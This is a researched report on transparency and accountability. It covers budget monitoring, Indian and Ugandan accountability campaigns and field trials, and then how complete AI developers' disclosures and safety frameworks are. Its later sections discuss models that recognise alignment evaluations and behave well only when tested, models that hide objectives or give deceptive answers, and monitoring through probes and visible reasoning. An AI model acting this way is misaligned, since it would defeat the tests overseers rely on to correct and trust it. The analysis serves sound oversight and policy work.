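Reading a budget would be a poor use of most people's time. Suppose someone in a country of 10 million people spends 50 hours on the national accounts and gets a wasteful $20 million contract cancelled. That saves $2 per person, so the reader gains only $2 for 50 hours of work, the same amount as people who did nothing. Ugandan head teachers had a much better reason to pursue their missing grants, because the money belonged to their own schools.

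Martínez Oriol and Ferreira add that budget documents are hard to interpret, and that even people who could use them may not trust the figures or see why they matter. Peixoto recalls a speech at an open data conference about a schoolgirl called Amina, who would look up her school's allocation on a government portal, notice that the money had not arrived and report it on a website. The government would then deal with whoever was responsible. Peixoto writes that the audience wrongly took every step for granted.

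Reading a budget is more worthwhile for an intermediary that does it professionally than for an individual, because many readers can use its analysis. Its staff also get faster each year because most of a budget keeps the same structure.

### What budget groups do

Robinson's *Budget Analysis and Policy Advocacy* looks at six such groups, in Brazil, Croatia, India, Mexico, South Africa and Uganda. They analyse public spending independently of the government and use the results to argue for more open budgets and more spending on the poor. They often compare what a government promised with what it spent and explain the difference to legislators and reporters.

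One of the best-known successes is Campaign 789, run by India's National Campaign for Dalit Human Rights. Dalits are at the bottom of the Hindu caste system. Under the Scheduled Caste Sub-Plan policy, Indian governments are supposed to reserve a share of their development spending for Dalits, roughly equal to the Dalit share of the population.

The campaign's case concerned Delhi, which was about to host the 2010 Commonwealth Games. The budget alone would have looked encouraging because it showed money under the sub-plan. To find out where the money went, activists needed spending records, which they obtained through India's Right to Information Act. The records showed that Delhi had spent money meant for Dalits on the Games.

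The Dalit campaign needed people who knew both the spending rules and the budget's classification system. According to the International Budget Partnership, the campaign has an impressive record of training activists and community leaders to understand budgets. It also needed allies, including members of parliament who took up the issue and journalists who covered it.

The home minister was the official who could respond, because his ministry oversees Delhi as a union territory. On 31 August 2010 he told Parliament that using 6.78 billion rupees (about $145 million at the time) from the sub-plan for Games infrastructure "appears to be wrong", according to Grassroots Justice Network's *Tracking Funds for India's Most Deprived*. That year the national government also implemented budget code 789, which labels money reserved for disadvantaged communities so that officials can't divert it as easily.

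The new code was a real gain, but the International Budget Partnership says that change for communities has been slow. State governments have been harder to influence than the national one because of entrenched discrimination and divisions within the political parties.

The campaign needed the rule reserving money for Dalits as well as the published budget. Without the rule, spending the money on stadiums would have been just a policy choice that activists disliked, and the minister would have had nothing to concede.

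Case studies like this one can't show how often such campaigns work. The International Budget Partnership has worked with the Dalit campaign, and organisations have more reason to write up their partners' victories than their defeats. If 100 groups had the same documents, skills and allies, and 95 failed, case studies of the other five would still make it look as if those resources lead to success. Estimating the success rate requires studies that include the failures.

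### Does a free press need free elections?

Lindstedt and Naurin (2005), in *Transparency and Corruption*, compared 107 countries. They start from an official deciding whether to take a bribe, who will do so if

benefit of the bribe > probability of being held to account × cost of being held to account

The company in the first section made the same calculation about skipping a safety test. Transparency can raise the probability only if somebody spreads the information, the public can understand it, and someone can punish the official. Lindstedt and Naurin use the word "publicity" only for information that has reached a broad audience, so an unread document in an archive is transparent but has no publicity.

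Their measure of transparency is the freedom of the press, and their measure of the ability to punish is how free and fair elections are, both on scales from 0 to 10. In their main results, each extra point of press freedom changes a country's corruption score (also from 0 to 10) by about

0.15 − 0.08 × election score

Where elections are fully free, each extra point of press freedom goes with about 0.65 points less corruption. At an election score of 5, the difference is only 0.25 points, which is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Lindstedt and Naurin found a reasonably certain link between a freer press and less corruption only in countries scoring above 6 for elections.

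Accounting for election quality greatly changes the estimated effect of press freedom on corruption. An earlier study calculated that if Nigeria had Norway's press freedom, its corruption would fall to the level of Belgium, which ranked 26th in Lindstedt and Naurin's data. When Lindstedt and Naurin accounted for the quality of Nigeria's elections, they estimated that the country would move only from 108th to 81st, level with Albania, and they could not be confident that it would move at all.

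Elections also seem to need the press. Where press freedom was below about 5, freer elections went with more corruption, not less.

A free press was associated with less corruption only in countries where people could expect a reasonable amount of schooling. In the most educated countries, this was true even under authoritarian governments. When Lindstedt and Naurin accounted for education and elections together, the role of elections was no longer statistically significant. It would therefore be too strong to say that transparency works only in democracies.

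The study has the usual weaknesses of comparing countries at one point in time, and it measures corruption by people's perceptions. Lindstedt and Naurin also didn't measure whether governments publish their budgets. They chose press freedom instead because few corrupt acts turn up in public archives, while a reporter who digs for facts is a threat. Their result is therefore better evidence for the value of intermediaries than for the value of official disclosure.

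### Telling voters directly

If information fails because it doesn't reach voters, campaigners could take it to them. *Voter information campaigns and political accountability* (Dunning, Grossman and colleagues, 2019) reports the largest test of this idea, a set of coordinated randomised trials known as Metaketa I. Seven research teams planned trials in six countries, agreed on the analysis before seeing any data, and promised to publish the results whatever they were. Six trials went ahead, two in Uganda and one each in Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso and Mexico, with 24,007 observations in all. The seventh, in India, ran into practical problems.

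In the two months before an election, the teams gave randomly chosen voters a flyer, text message or video about how the incumbent had performed compared with other politicians. In Brazil and Mexico the information was about misuse of municipal funds, and in one of the Ugandan trials it was about irregularities in local budgets.

Voters had plenty to learn, since their beliefs about their politicians' performance correlated at only 0.05 with the records across the trials.

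Yet the information made no clear difference to how they voted. Voters who received better news than they expected became 0.6 percentage points more likely to support the incumbent (margin of error −2.0 to 3.2). Bad news also raised support, by 0.4 points (−2.8 to 3.5). Dunning and colleagues tried 18,886 variations of the analysis, and fewer than 1 percent showed a significant effect on vote choice. The trials could have missed a small effect. The margin of error for bad news includes a drop of nearly 3 points in support for a badly performing mayor, which would matter in a close race.

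The Brazilian result is the most puzzling, because published audits did hurt corrupt mayors there, especially in places with local radio. This is possibly because people receive flyers individually, whereas voters who hear a radio report know their neighbours have heard the news too, and the mayor's opponents can campaign on it.

Three of the teams tested this explanation by also showing the information to voters in public. Good news then had a large effect, though most of it came from one trial, and bad news still had no effect. Accountability depends on voters responding to bad news, so these results only weakly support the explanation. Most voters may not have cared enough. On average, the information did not change their view of the incumbent's honesty or effort.

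*To Know Is To Act?* (Schnell 2023), a more optimistic review, concludes that citizens do react to information about corruption, even in countries with weak institutions. Both findings can be true if reactions depend on how people hear the news and what else is going on at the time.

### Helping communities organise

Campaigners can also help people act on information. *Can Transparency and Accountability Programs Improve Health?* (Arkedis, Creighton and colleagues, 2019) describes the Transparency for Development trial, which tried to help communities in Indonesia and Tanzania get better care for mothers and newborn babies. In each country, the trial offered the programme to 100 communities and compared them with 100 others. A trained facilitator brought interested residents together, told them about local problems with care, and helped them plan actions they chose themselves.

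On average the programme had no significant effect on the care women received, or on how able recent mothers felt to change things. The researchers also followed what happened inside the communities, which shows where the chain broke:

- In 87 percent of communities, participants said they had completed at least one activity they had planned.
- In about 45 percent, interviews suggested that they had achieved what they were trying to do.
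- In 35 percent, they could name a tangible improvement about a year and a half later.
- In 14 percent of the Indonesian communities and 4 percent of the Tanzanian ones, they could name two.

Persuading people to act was easier than getting results. About half the communities that acted got what they wanted, and a single success, such as one repair to a clinic, is unlikely to change the health of a whole community. However, the Ash Center's *Transparency for Development* brief reports that significantly more of the people who attended the meetings felt confident afterwards in their own ability to bring about change.

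An experiment in Uganda inspired this programme. Björkman and Svensson arranged meetings where residents and health workers discussed the local clinic's performance. VoxDev's *Does bottom-up accountability work?* reports that the experiment covered 50 rural clinics and that deaths among children under five fell by 33 percent. Donato and Garcia Mosqueira later reanalysed the original data in *Power to the people?* and confirmed the results.

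A larger trial that copied the programme as closely as possible did not produce the same result. Raffler, Posner and Parkerson (2026), in *Can Citizen Pressure Be Induced to Improve Public Service Provision?*, studied 187 Ugandan health centres and 7,288 households. Facilitators gave residents and staff a report card comparing their centre with the district average, with pictures for people who could not read. About 100 residents came to a typical community meeting. Representatives then met the staff to agree on what each side would do, and the facilitators returned every six months to check progress.

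After 20 months, residents were not monitoring health workers any more closely or putting more pressure on them. On average, clinic use, child mortality and other health outcomes had not improved either. Treatment got slightly better, and centres were 5.9 percentage points less likely to run out of key drugs. Since pressure from residents had not increased, Raffler and colleagues think the programme itself led staff to change their behaviour.

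They suggest several reasons why residents didn't put pressure on health workers. Residents couldn't tell whether poor care was the fault of lazy staff or of a government that didn't send enough drugs, and the staff had an incentive to blame the government. Residents also had no way to punish a bad health worker, so it would be rational for them not to spend time monitoring one.

The original experiment may still have been right, since it took place about ten years earlier, when Ugandan health care was much worse and had more room to improve. In the newer trial, child deaths did fall in the areas where they had been high at the start. But the programme saved many lives in the first trial and none on average in the second, so it is a poor basis for a general rule about citizen power.

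### Voice and teeth

Results like these led Fox (2015), in *Social Accountability*, to reread 25 evaluations and divide them into two groups. "Tactical" efforts give people information and rely on them to organise and on officials to listen. "Strategic" efforts combine several methods, make it easier for people to act together ("voice"), and strengthen the state's capacity to respond ("teeth"). Fox finds that the evidence for strategic efforts is much more promising.

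Prosecutions were rare in Olken's road experiment, so Fox argues that the audited officials mainly feared how villagers would react when the auditors read out their findings. This interpretation fits the stronger effect of audits before village elections, but Olken did not test audits without the public reading. Many development officials instead took the experiment as proof that audits from above work and villagers' monitoring doesn't. Indonesia went on to extend central audits to more than 80 percent of local projects in 70,000 villages, but its records do not show whether anyone still read the findings aloud.

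The later trials support the negative half of Fox's account fairly well. Information alone did little in Metaketa I, and help with organising did not add much in the other two trials, where participants had little power over officials. Voters, however, do have power, because they can remove a politician. The Metaketa campaigns failed at an earlier step because the information did not change what voters thought, and giving voters more power would not have fixed that.

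Fairly simple information has also worked in some cases. Arkedis and colleagues cite a study in which Indonesian villagers who learned how much subsidised rice they were entitled to received 26 percent more subsidy. They cite another from Pakistan, in which publishing test scores improved education in places where parents could choose between several schools. These results are harder to predict from Fox's division. The villagers were claiming something specific for themselves, much like the Ugandan head teachers, and the Pakistani parents could move their children to another school without organising anyone.

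The evidence for the positive half of the claim is weaker. In the Ugandan clinic trial, the improvement in treatment nearly doubled where local government officials, who could discipline health workers, came to the meetings. But attendance was not randomized, and more diligent officials may have both attended and run better districts. Their presence also made no difference to citizen pressure, so this looks more like officials' disciplinary power working without citizen pressure than the two reinforcing each other.

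Another experiment in Uganda, which Raffler and colleagues also cite, gave voters information about politicians' performance between elections. Their performance improved afterwards, but only in competitive constituencies, where voters had a realistic chance of replacing them. That fits Fox's view that the ability to punish matters, though again the trial did not assign competition at random.

None of these trials randomly assigned a strategic campaign, which would be hard to do because such campaigns take years and people tend to start them where they already see an opening. Fox also sorted the evaluations after their results were known, which makes it easier to see a pattern. So we know more about what fails on its own than about how reliably the combination succeeds.

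Fox fairly objects to the conclusion that citizen monitoring "doesn't work". In Mexico, at most a third of the regional councils that oversaw a rural food programme managed to act independently, but the scheme worked for the millions of poor people whose councils did. A lawmaker might accept that success rate if the scheme costs little. In the Transparency for Development trial, though, the successes in a third of communities were too small to produce a measurable improvement in women's care overall.

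### More data than users

People who work in the field have drawn similar lessons. Carothers and Brechenmacher want them to move from tactical to strategic work and to explain what accountability is for, because "accountability for accountability's sake" attracts few allies. They suggest working with protest movements as well as technical advocacy groups, and relying less on international norms and more on arguments that matter within each country. Protest alone may not be enough either, since some anti-corruption movements have helped to bring down governments and then struggled to reform the system that produced them.

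Martínez Oriol and Ferreira argue that transparency work has focused on supplying information, often without a clear idea of who would use it. Governments and donors have built portals with little input from the intended users. There is little evidence that even legislators and budget officials make full use of the data.

Proposed ways to help people use published budgets include designing tools for particular users and training people to read budgets. Argentina, Indonesia, Mexico and several other countries have held contests using open budget data, and some governments have learned new things from the entries. Contests can help find people who can read a budget, but they can't give those people a reason to keep doing it or someone to take their findings to.

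The shortage of users also weakens political support for fiscal transparency, because few people will defend a portal they have never used. Its gains are slow and spread thinly, unlike the obvious benefits of digital payments, so that support remains fragile. Martínez Oriol and Ferreira report that many people in the field believe international funding is falling, and that the United States, traditionally a major donor, has cut its programmes. Budget groups may therefore become scarcer as budget data becomes more plentiful. Ferreira manages a network that promotes fiscal openness, so she has an interest in the funding but little reason to exaggerate how rarely people use its product.

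### Can AI tools replace skilled readers?

AI tools should ease the shortage of people who can analyse a budget. Someone with no training can now ask in plain language how much a government allocated to an agency and how much the agency spent. That could save a small group with shrinking funds weeks of work.

Peixoto divides the path from disclosure to accountability into four steps: the government publishes the data, the data reaches people, they make sense of it, and the government responds. AI helps with the second and third steps. It can't supply spending data that a government has left out of its portal, and it can't make a minister respond. An AI agent could send its findings straight to journalists or an official's superiors, as Peixoto suggests, but they would still have to decide that the matter was worth pursuing.

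Clearer explanations may not be enough to make people act. In the Ugandan clinic trial, illustrated report cards and guided discussions did not lead residents to put more pressure on the staff.

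## How complete and reliable are the disclosures AI developers publish?

Most leading AI developers publish something about their models, but usually not enough for outsiders to verify their claims. They disclose a lot about how people are allowed to use a model and how well it performs, but much less about what they trained it on or how much risk they would accept. Even a complete and honest report of a safety test may reveal little about how the model will behave once people are using it.

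### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers proposed the model card in 2019 as a standard way to document an AI model, but developers did not have to use it. Liang and colleagues studied 32,111 model cards and found that developers had filled them in unevenly (cited in Zhu, 2026, *Silent Revision*).

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which a team of university researchers started in 2023, examines a few large developers much more closely. (A foundation model is a general-purpose model that others can build products on.) Its 100 indicators, each worth one point, cover what goes into a model, such as data and computing power; the model itself, including its risks and test results; and what happens after release, such as who uses it. Like the Open Budget Survey, the index gives credit for publishing information, whether or not the information is true.

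| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

Much of the rise in 2024 came from a change in method. The team asked companies to write their own reports instead of relying on what was already public, and each company released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. Some of this was easy to disclose, such as a statement that the company had not used human labour to create training data. Still, companies published information they had previously kept to themselves in response to a score with no legal force.

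The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret because most of the indicators changed. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the earlier progress has reversed, but 55 of its 100 indicators were new and only nine were unchanged. Some of the rest had become stricter. For example, a company could previously earn a point by loosely describing what its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained the model for.

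Only seven of the 23 companies the team contacted submitted reports, half as many as in 2024. The team compiled reports for six others from public sources, and these scored about half as high on average as the ones companies wrote themselves. So the drop in the average score from 58 to 41 doesn't measure how much less companies were disclosing.

Some of the decline was real, though, because some companies stopped answering questions they had answered before. AI21 Labs published the size of its training data in 2024 but not in 2025. OpenAI stopped naming the company that supplied its computing power. Meta described the behaviours it restricted in Llama 2 in a technical report but published no such report for Llama 4.

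### Which topics stay closed

Companies disclosed most about the rules and practicalities of using their models. On average, they earned 69 percent of the available points for their acceptable use policies and 75 percent for the protections they offer businesses and developers who use their models. They earned only 15 percent for basic properties of their training data (such as its size and mix of languages), 26 percent for computing power, and 25 percent for data on how people use the models.

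Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their data, and that companies see their computing resources as a competitive advantage. But these pressures can't explain everything, because IBM earned every point in the section on data and computing, while Midjourney and Mistral earned none.

The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses. A business that builds a model into its own product takes on some of its risks, so it has reason to ask how the developer made the model. This fits Fung and colleagues' finding that disclosers respond to users whose reactions affect them, though 13 companies are too few to prove much.

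IBM's score of 95 is weak evidence about disclosure for the most powerful models, which are the ones the new safety laws cover. IBM put the total cost of its model, the best documented in the index, at $10 million, far below the roughly $140 million needed to reach California's computing threshold. xAI, which does compete at the frontier, scored 14. IBM also wrote almost every answer in the format of the examples the index team had supplied. This may be good reporting, but Heald warned that organisations learn to report in the style assessors like.

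Companies also disclosed more about what their models can do than about the risks. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of capability, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results when the model came out. Three published evidence that their safeguards worked.

### How specific are the safety frameworks?

The index covers whether a developer discloses the level of risk it considers unacceptable, which seven of the 13 did, but not whether anyone could tell if the developer had exceeded that level. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to addressing this. It assesses the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria, drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

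The researchers scored each company from 0 to 100 percent on every criterion and published the passages and reasoning behind each score. They gave more credit for a firm promise ("we will") than for a discretionary one ("we may consider"). They then combined the scores, giving more weight to the criteria they thought mattered most. Anthropic came first with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33, the Emirati company G42 with 24, Meta with 21 and Google DeepMind with 20. Cohere came last with 8.

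| Part of the framework | Median | Highest-scoring company | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

The last column combines the best scores any company achieved on each criterion. If there were only two criteria and one company scored 80 and 10 while another scored 10 and 80, each would average 45, but a company that copied the better practice on both would score 80. The actual figure of 54 percent suggests that companies could triple the median score by adopting commitments their competitors have already made. It doesn't prove that one company could easily keep all of them at once.

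The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, since AI companies have had only a few years to develop practices that took other industries decades. The individual gaps are more informative than the totals:

- No company stated how much risk it would accept in terms of both probability and severity. OpenAI described severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but not how likely such harm would have to be before it was unacceptable.
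- Eight of the 12 gave few or no numerical thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A typical threshold was "meaningful uplift" to someone planning an attack, with no definition of "meaningful".
- No company set a clear numerical target for its safeguards, such as the highest acceptable rate at which users could get around them.
- No company promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

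These gaps matter under SB 53, because California can sue a large developer that breaks its own framework. OpenAI's framework includes one unusually precise threshold, for models that speed up AI research. A model meets it by helping to produce a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and continuing to do so for several months. An investigator with access to the company's records could check that, but nobody could say with confidence whether a model had provided "meaningful uplift".

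Some promises also depend on what competitors do. Anthropic's framework let the company lower its required safeguards if another developer had already produced an equally dangerous model without them, and OpenAI's had a similar clause. Frameworks are also hard to compare. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes differences in how developers define levels of risk, how often they test, and whether they would delete a dangerous model's weights or only pause development.

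Stelling and colleagues scored what companies promised in their frameworks, and a company may do more or less than it promises. xAI's framework included a commitment to share test results, but the company released Grok 4 without a model card. The rankings also depend on what the assessors choose to measure. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind in this study, but AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that covers more than frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent. SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, had also helped to write G42's framework, which ranked third.

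The scores apply to one point in time, and companies keep revising their frameworks, often without identifying every important change. Most of the documents also began as voluntary commitments, so they don't show what a legal duty produces. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, and Zhu notes that one of its commitments follows the wording of SB 53 almost exactly. Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic's voluntary policy instead because it was more comprehensive. This is early evidence from one company, but it suggests that a mandate can produce a less comprehensive document than the one a developer already publishes voluntarily.

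### What companies wrote under AB 2013

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence about California's AB 2013, which requires developers to describe their training data. It examines what companies posted when the law took effect in January 2026.

In a short document, OpenAI said that it uses publicly available data, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, which AI systems generate. These categories cover almost every possible source. Google published one brief statement for all its generative AI services, including advertising, YouTube and Gemini. It wrote that its datasets "may include or reference material that is subject to copyright". Anthropic gave the most detail, including some information about how it acquired and processed its data. But Shen and colleagues judge that none of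 the statements is specific enough to protect personal data or copyright.

The law allowed much of this vagueness. An early version of the bill required a description of the data, but after industry objections legislators changed this to "a high-level summary". They also let developers give a general range for the number of data points.

One of three fallacies that Shen and colleagues identify in laws like AB 2013 is the specification gap, in which a law requires information that does not serve the law's purpose. An illustrator looking for a particular drawing needs to be able to search the dataset, and an auditor checking whether the data represents the population needs a large random sample or the whole dataset. AB 2013 does not require developers to provide either kind of access.

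Nobody makes sure that AI companies disclose what they should or that their statements are true. American food labels, which inspired many proposals for AI, have the same weakness. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration sampled products at random and found that 48 percent misstated their vitamin A and C content, but it later abandoned random checks. Training data is harder to check than vitamin content because a model may never reproduce a text it was trained on and can sometimes reproduce a passage that was not in its training data.

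If California enforces AB 2013 through its unfair competition law, the maximum penalty is $2,500 per violation. Anthropic settled a single copyright lawsuit for $1.5 billion, as Wan and colleagues note. That equals 600,000 maximum penalties. A company that thinks a detailed disclosure might help copyright owners sue therefore has a strong financial reason to stay vague.

Even a useful and true disclosure may not change what companies do, so the impact gap remains. If every good model uses copyrighted books, a customer who objects has no good alternative. Companies may also respond in ways that lawmakers didn't intend. After food makers had to declare sesame as an allergen, more products listed it, because a company is less likely to be penalized for declaring too much than too little. Google's "may include" similarly protects the company from an accusation that it hid its use of copyrighted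 material, but it doesn't help any particular author.

The European Union's rules avoid some of these problems. Developers must summarize their training data in a standard template, which makes the summaries easier to compare, and the Commission can impose large fines. Wan and colleagues expect the rules to make companies more open about training data. They designed their 2025 indicators to match the template, so later editions of the index should help test this prediction.

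### What a test result depends on

Auditors can check a budget figure against what happened. If a village reports spending $8,800 on a road, they can look for the payments and dig up the road, as Olken's engineers did. A safety test result depends on who tested the model, which tasks they gave it and how they gave them, so a different test might have produced a different result.

Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task in 20 percent of attempts, and the developer's framework treats a success rate above 50 percent as dangerous. If testers allow one attempt, the model scores 20 percent, well below the threshold. If they allow five independent attempts and count any success, it scores 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent, which is above the threshold. The developer could truthfully report either figure, but the second is probably the better guide because a real attacker can try as often as they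 like. Yet Stelling and colleagues assessed 12 frameworks and, in five of them, found no recognition that testers should try as hard as a realistic attacker would.

Test scores can also be misleading if the model was trained on the test questions. For example, a model trained on the requests in a safety test may refuse them but comply with slightly different ones. No company in the 2025 transparency index adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests.

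Outsiders could investigate both problems by rerunning the tests, but only IBM published the code and prompts needed to repeat its risk tests. Other developers have good reason to keep some material, such as questions about making biological weapons, private, but they could still let a trusted evaluator use it.

### Models that recognise tests

Rerunning a test is less helpful if the model behaves well only because it detects that it is being tested. Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly detected when they were in an emissions test and polluted less until it was over. Engineers programmed the cars to do this, but an AI model could learn to tell tests from real use without anyone intending it.

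The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. These evaluations check whether a model behaves as its developer intends, for instance when it could deceive someone.

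If a model can recognise when it is being tested, a truthful safety report could be misleading. Suppose a model would do something harmful in 5 percent of realistic situations, and testers run 100 independent scenarios. If the model never recognises a test, the chance that they see at least one harmful act is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99 percent. If it recognises 96 percent of the scenarios as tests and always behaves well in those, the chance of harm in each scenario falls to 0.04 × 0.05 = 0.002, and the chance of seeing any harm in 100 scenarios falls to about 18 percent. The testers would probably see no harm and report a clean result.

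The institute's figure doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 is such a model. A model can consider that a situation might be a test without being sure of it, and neither suspicion nor certainty means that it would behave worse if it thought the situation was real. A model that suspects a test almost everywhere, including in ordinary work, might also behave well almost everywhere. To interpret the 96 percent, a reader would need to know how often the model suspects a test in real use and whether its behaviour changes when it does.

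Investigators can look for such suspicions in the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. This method is becoming less dependable because, according to the same institute report, the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. A model might therefore recognise a test without leaving a written sign of it.

### Claims that behaviour can't prove

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that better behavioural tests would not be enough to verify these claims. A model that hides an objective during testing can produce exactly the same record as a model that has no hidden objective.

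Behavioural tests work well for purposes such as measuring bias or showing that a model has a particular ability. If a model completes a cyberattack once, that shows it can carry one out. It is much harder to show that a model has no hidden objective or would never deceive its developer.

Seth and Sankarapu think that SB 53 and similar rules presuppose evidence that independent evaluators can't currently obtain. This is somewhat too strong for SB 53, which requires developers to summarise their risk assessments, not to prove that their models are safe. But the catastrophic risks covered by the law include a model evading its developer's control. A developer that reports a low risk of this is implicitly claiming to know how the model would behave if it detected no signs of a test.

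Seth and Sankarapu propose adding evidence from inside the model. One method is a linear probe, a simple statistical tool that detects patterns in a model's internal activity. In one study they cite, probes caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1 percent of honest ones. At those rates, if only one answer in a thousand were deceptive, probes would raise about ten false alarms for every deceptive answer they caught. Probes also require access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators rarely have. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that such methods are not yet mature enough to settle the question.

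A test report can still be useful if it discloses these limits, though disclosing them doesn't prove that a model is safe. Someone who reads only that a model behaved well in 100 scenarios may trust the result too much. If the report also states that the model suspected a test in 96 of them, the reader knows to give the result less weight, and a regulator knows to ask for other evidence.

SB 53 does not specifically require transparency reports to state how often a model recognised that it was being tested. If lawmakers added a general duty to discuss the limits of testing, developers could meet it with a sentence warning that models may behave differently in real use. That warning would be as safe for the company, and about as informative, as Google's statement that its data may include copyrighted material. A more useful rule would require developers to report how often the model recognised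 each test, how they measured this, and, for comparison, how often it identified ordinary use as a test.

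## What do AI developers leave out or change without saying so?

When AI developers revise their safety frameworks, they usually explain only some of the changes. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, compared successive versions and found that developers' accounts failed to identify 64 percent of the important changes, or 30 percent on a more lenient count. Developers have also withdrawn old texts, published model cards late, and said little about the models they use only in-house. Some of these gaps are the developers' choice, but lawmakers left others open.

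### Counting silent revisions

A silent revision is a material change to a safety framework that the developer does not identify in its account of the revision. To count silent revisions, Zhu collected 43 framework versions from twelve developers, including files that replaced earlier ones under the same label. Zhu also collected anything the developers published to explain a revision, such as a changelog or an announcement.

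Seven of the developers had issued more than one version. Zhu traced every commitment, 710 in all, through twelve of their revisions. A commitment is any statement that the developer will, or may, do something. A change is material if it alters what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who carries it out, how binding it is, what the developer will disclose, or what follows from a test result. Replacing "we will" with "we may" is material, but rewording a promise without changing its strength is not.

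The next step was to ask what someone would learn from the developer's account alone. A change is announced if the account tells the reader that the commitment changed and in which direction. It is partly announced if the account mentions the commitment or its topic but not the direction or substance, and silent if the account does neither. This gives two rates:

strict rate = (partly announced + silent) ÷ all material changes

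lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

Suppose a developer makes 20 material changes in a revision, announces 6, partly announces 7 and doesn't mention the other 7. The strict rate of unannounced changes, which includes the partly announced ones, is 14 ÷ 20, or 70 percent. The lenient rate, which excludes them, is 7 ÷ 20, or 35 percent.

Microsoft's 2026 revision of its framework contains a typical partly announced change. The company had promised to discuss improvements to the framework every six months, and now promises to do so at least every twelve. The changelog describes this as "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". Readers can tell from this that the schedule changed, but not that the discussions may now be half as frequent.

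### What developers announced

Developers published some account of eight of the twelve revisions. Those eight contained 392 material changes. Developers announced 140 of them, partly announced 134 and did not announce 118.

| Revision | Form of the account | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 1 to 2026 version | List | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | Prose | 32 | 75% | 41% |
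| Naver, 2024 version to 2.0 | Prose | 24 | 71% | 25% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | List | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | Prose | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | List | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | List | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | List | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| xAI, four revisions | None | 88 | – | – |

Zhu found no account of any xAI revision and so left the company out of the headline rates. Counting its 88 changes as silent would raise the strict rate from 64 to 71 percent and the lenient rate from 30 to 43 percent.

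One of those changes removed a promise that was unusually easy to check. xAI had said it would deploy a model only if it was dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher's account for the watchdog group the Midas Project, reports that a week after publishing such a limit in August 2025, xAI released a coding model that was dishonest 71.9 percent of the time. The company argued that the limit did not apply to a coding tool. In June 2026 it replaced the number with a general promise to judge whether risks were acceptable.

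Anthropic has gone furthest in disclosing its changes. Between May 2025 and July 2026 it published a redline, a marked-up copy showing every edit, for each revision of its main framework except the largest. Zhu traced one of the redlined revisions separately and found five material changes. The redline marked all five, but the written summaries published with it did not identify two of them on the strict count.

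Version 3.0, from February 2026, was the exception. Anthropic's account of the changes ran to more than 14,000 words and explained why the company was giving up its commitment to pause unilaterally, but it did not identify 58 of the 86 material changes on the strict count. For example, it didn't mention that Anthropic had dropped a promise to maintain a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Across the eight revisions, accounts with more separate items tended to leave out less, and length mattered less than the number of items, but eight cases can't establish much.

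People can only debate changes they know about. In April 2025 OpenAI published a twelve-item changelog with its new framework. One item disclosed that OpenAI could adjust its safeguards if rivals lacked them. Fortune (2025) reported this the next day, and experts disagreed publicly about the new policy. But the changelog did not mention that OpenAI had weakened a promise to keep enabling outside researchers and governments to test its models. The new framework left such testing to the company's discretion.

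### Which way the changes went

Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75 percent) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it out of the framework. Zhu counts a commitment as weakened if it was strengthened in some ways and weakened in others. Leaving those cases out lowers the share to 70 percent.

The 75 percent also excludes 173 new commitments. If each counts as a strengthening, weakenings make up about 48 percent of all changes. So a framework can grow longer while its existing commitments get weaker. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) similarly found that five leading developers had published fuller frameworks but that these had "weak teeth".

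Developers were also less open about weakenings than strengthenings, failing to identify 70 percent of weakenings and 52 percent of strengthenings on the strict count. Google DeepMind used to define one dangerous capability as AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". In September 2025, it cut the example and replaced the dates with "historical", while its announcement said it had "sharpened" its definitions.

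This difference almost disappears on the lenient count, where 33 percent of weakenings and 30 percent of strengthenings are silent. Developers therefore mentioned the relevant topic about as often when they weakened a commitment as when they strengthened one, but they were more likely to leave out the direction of the change when they weakened it.

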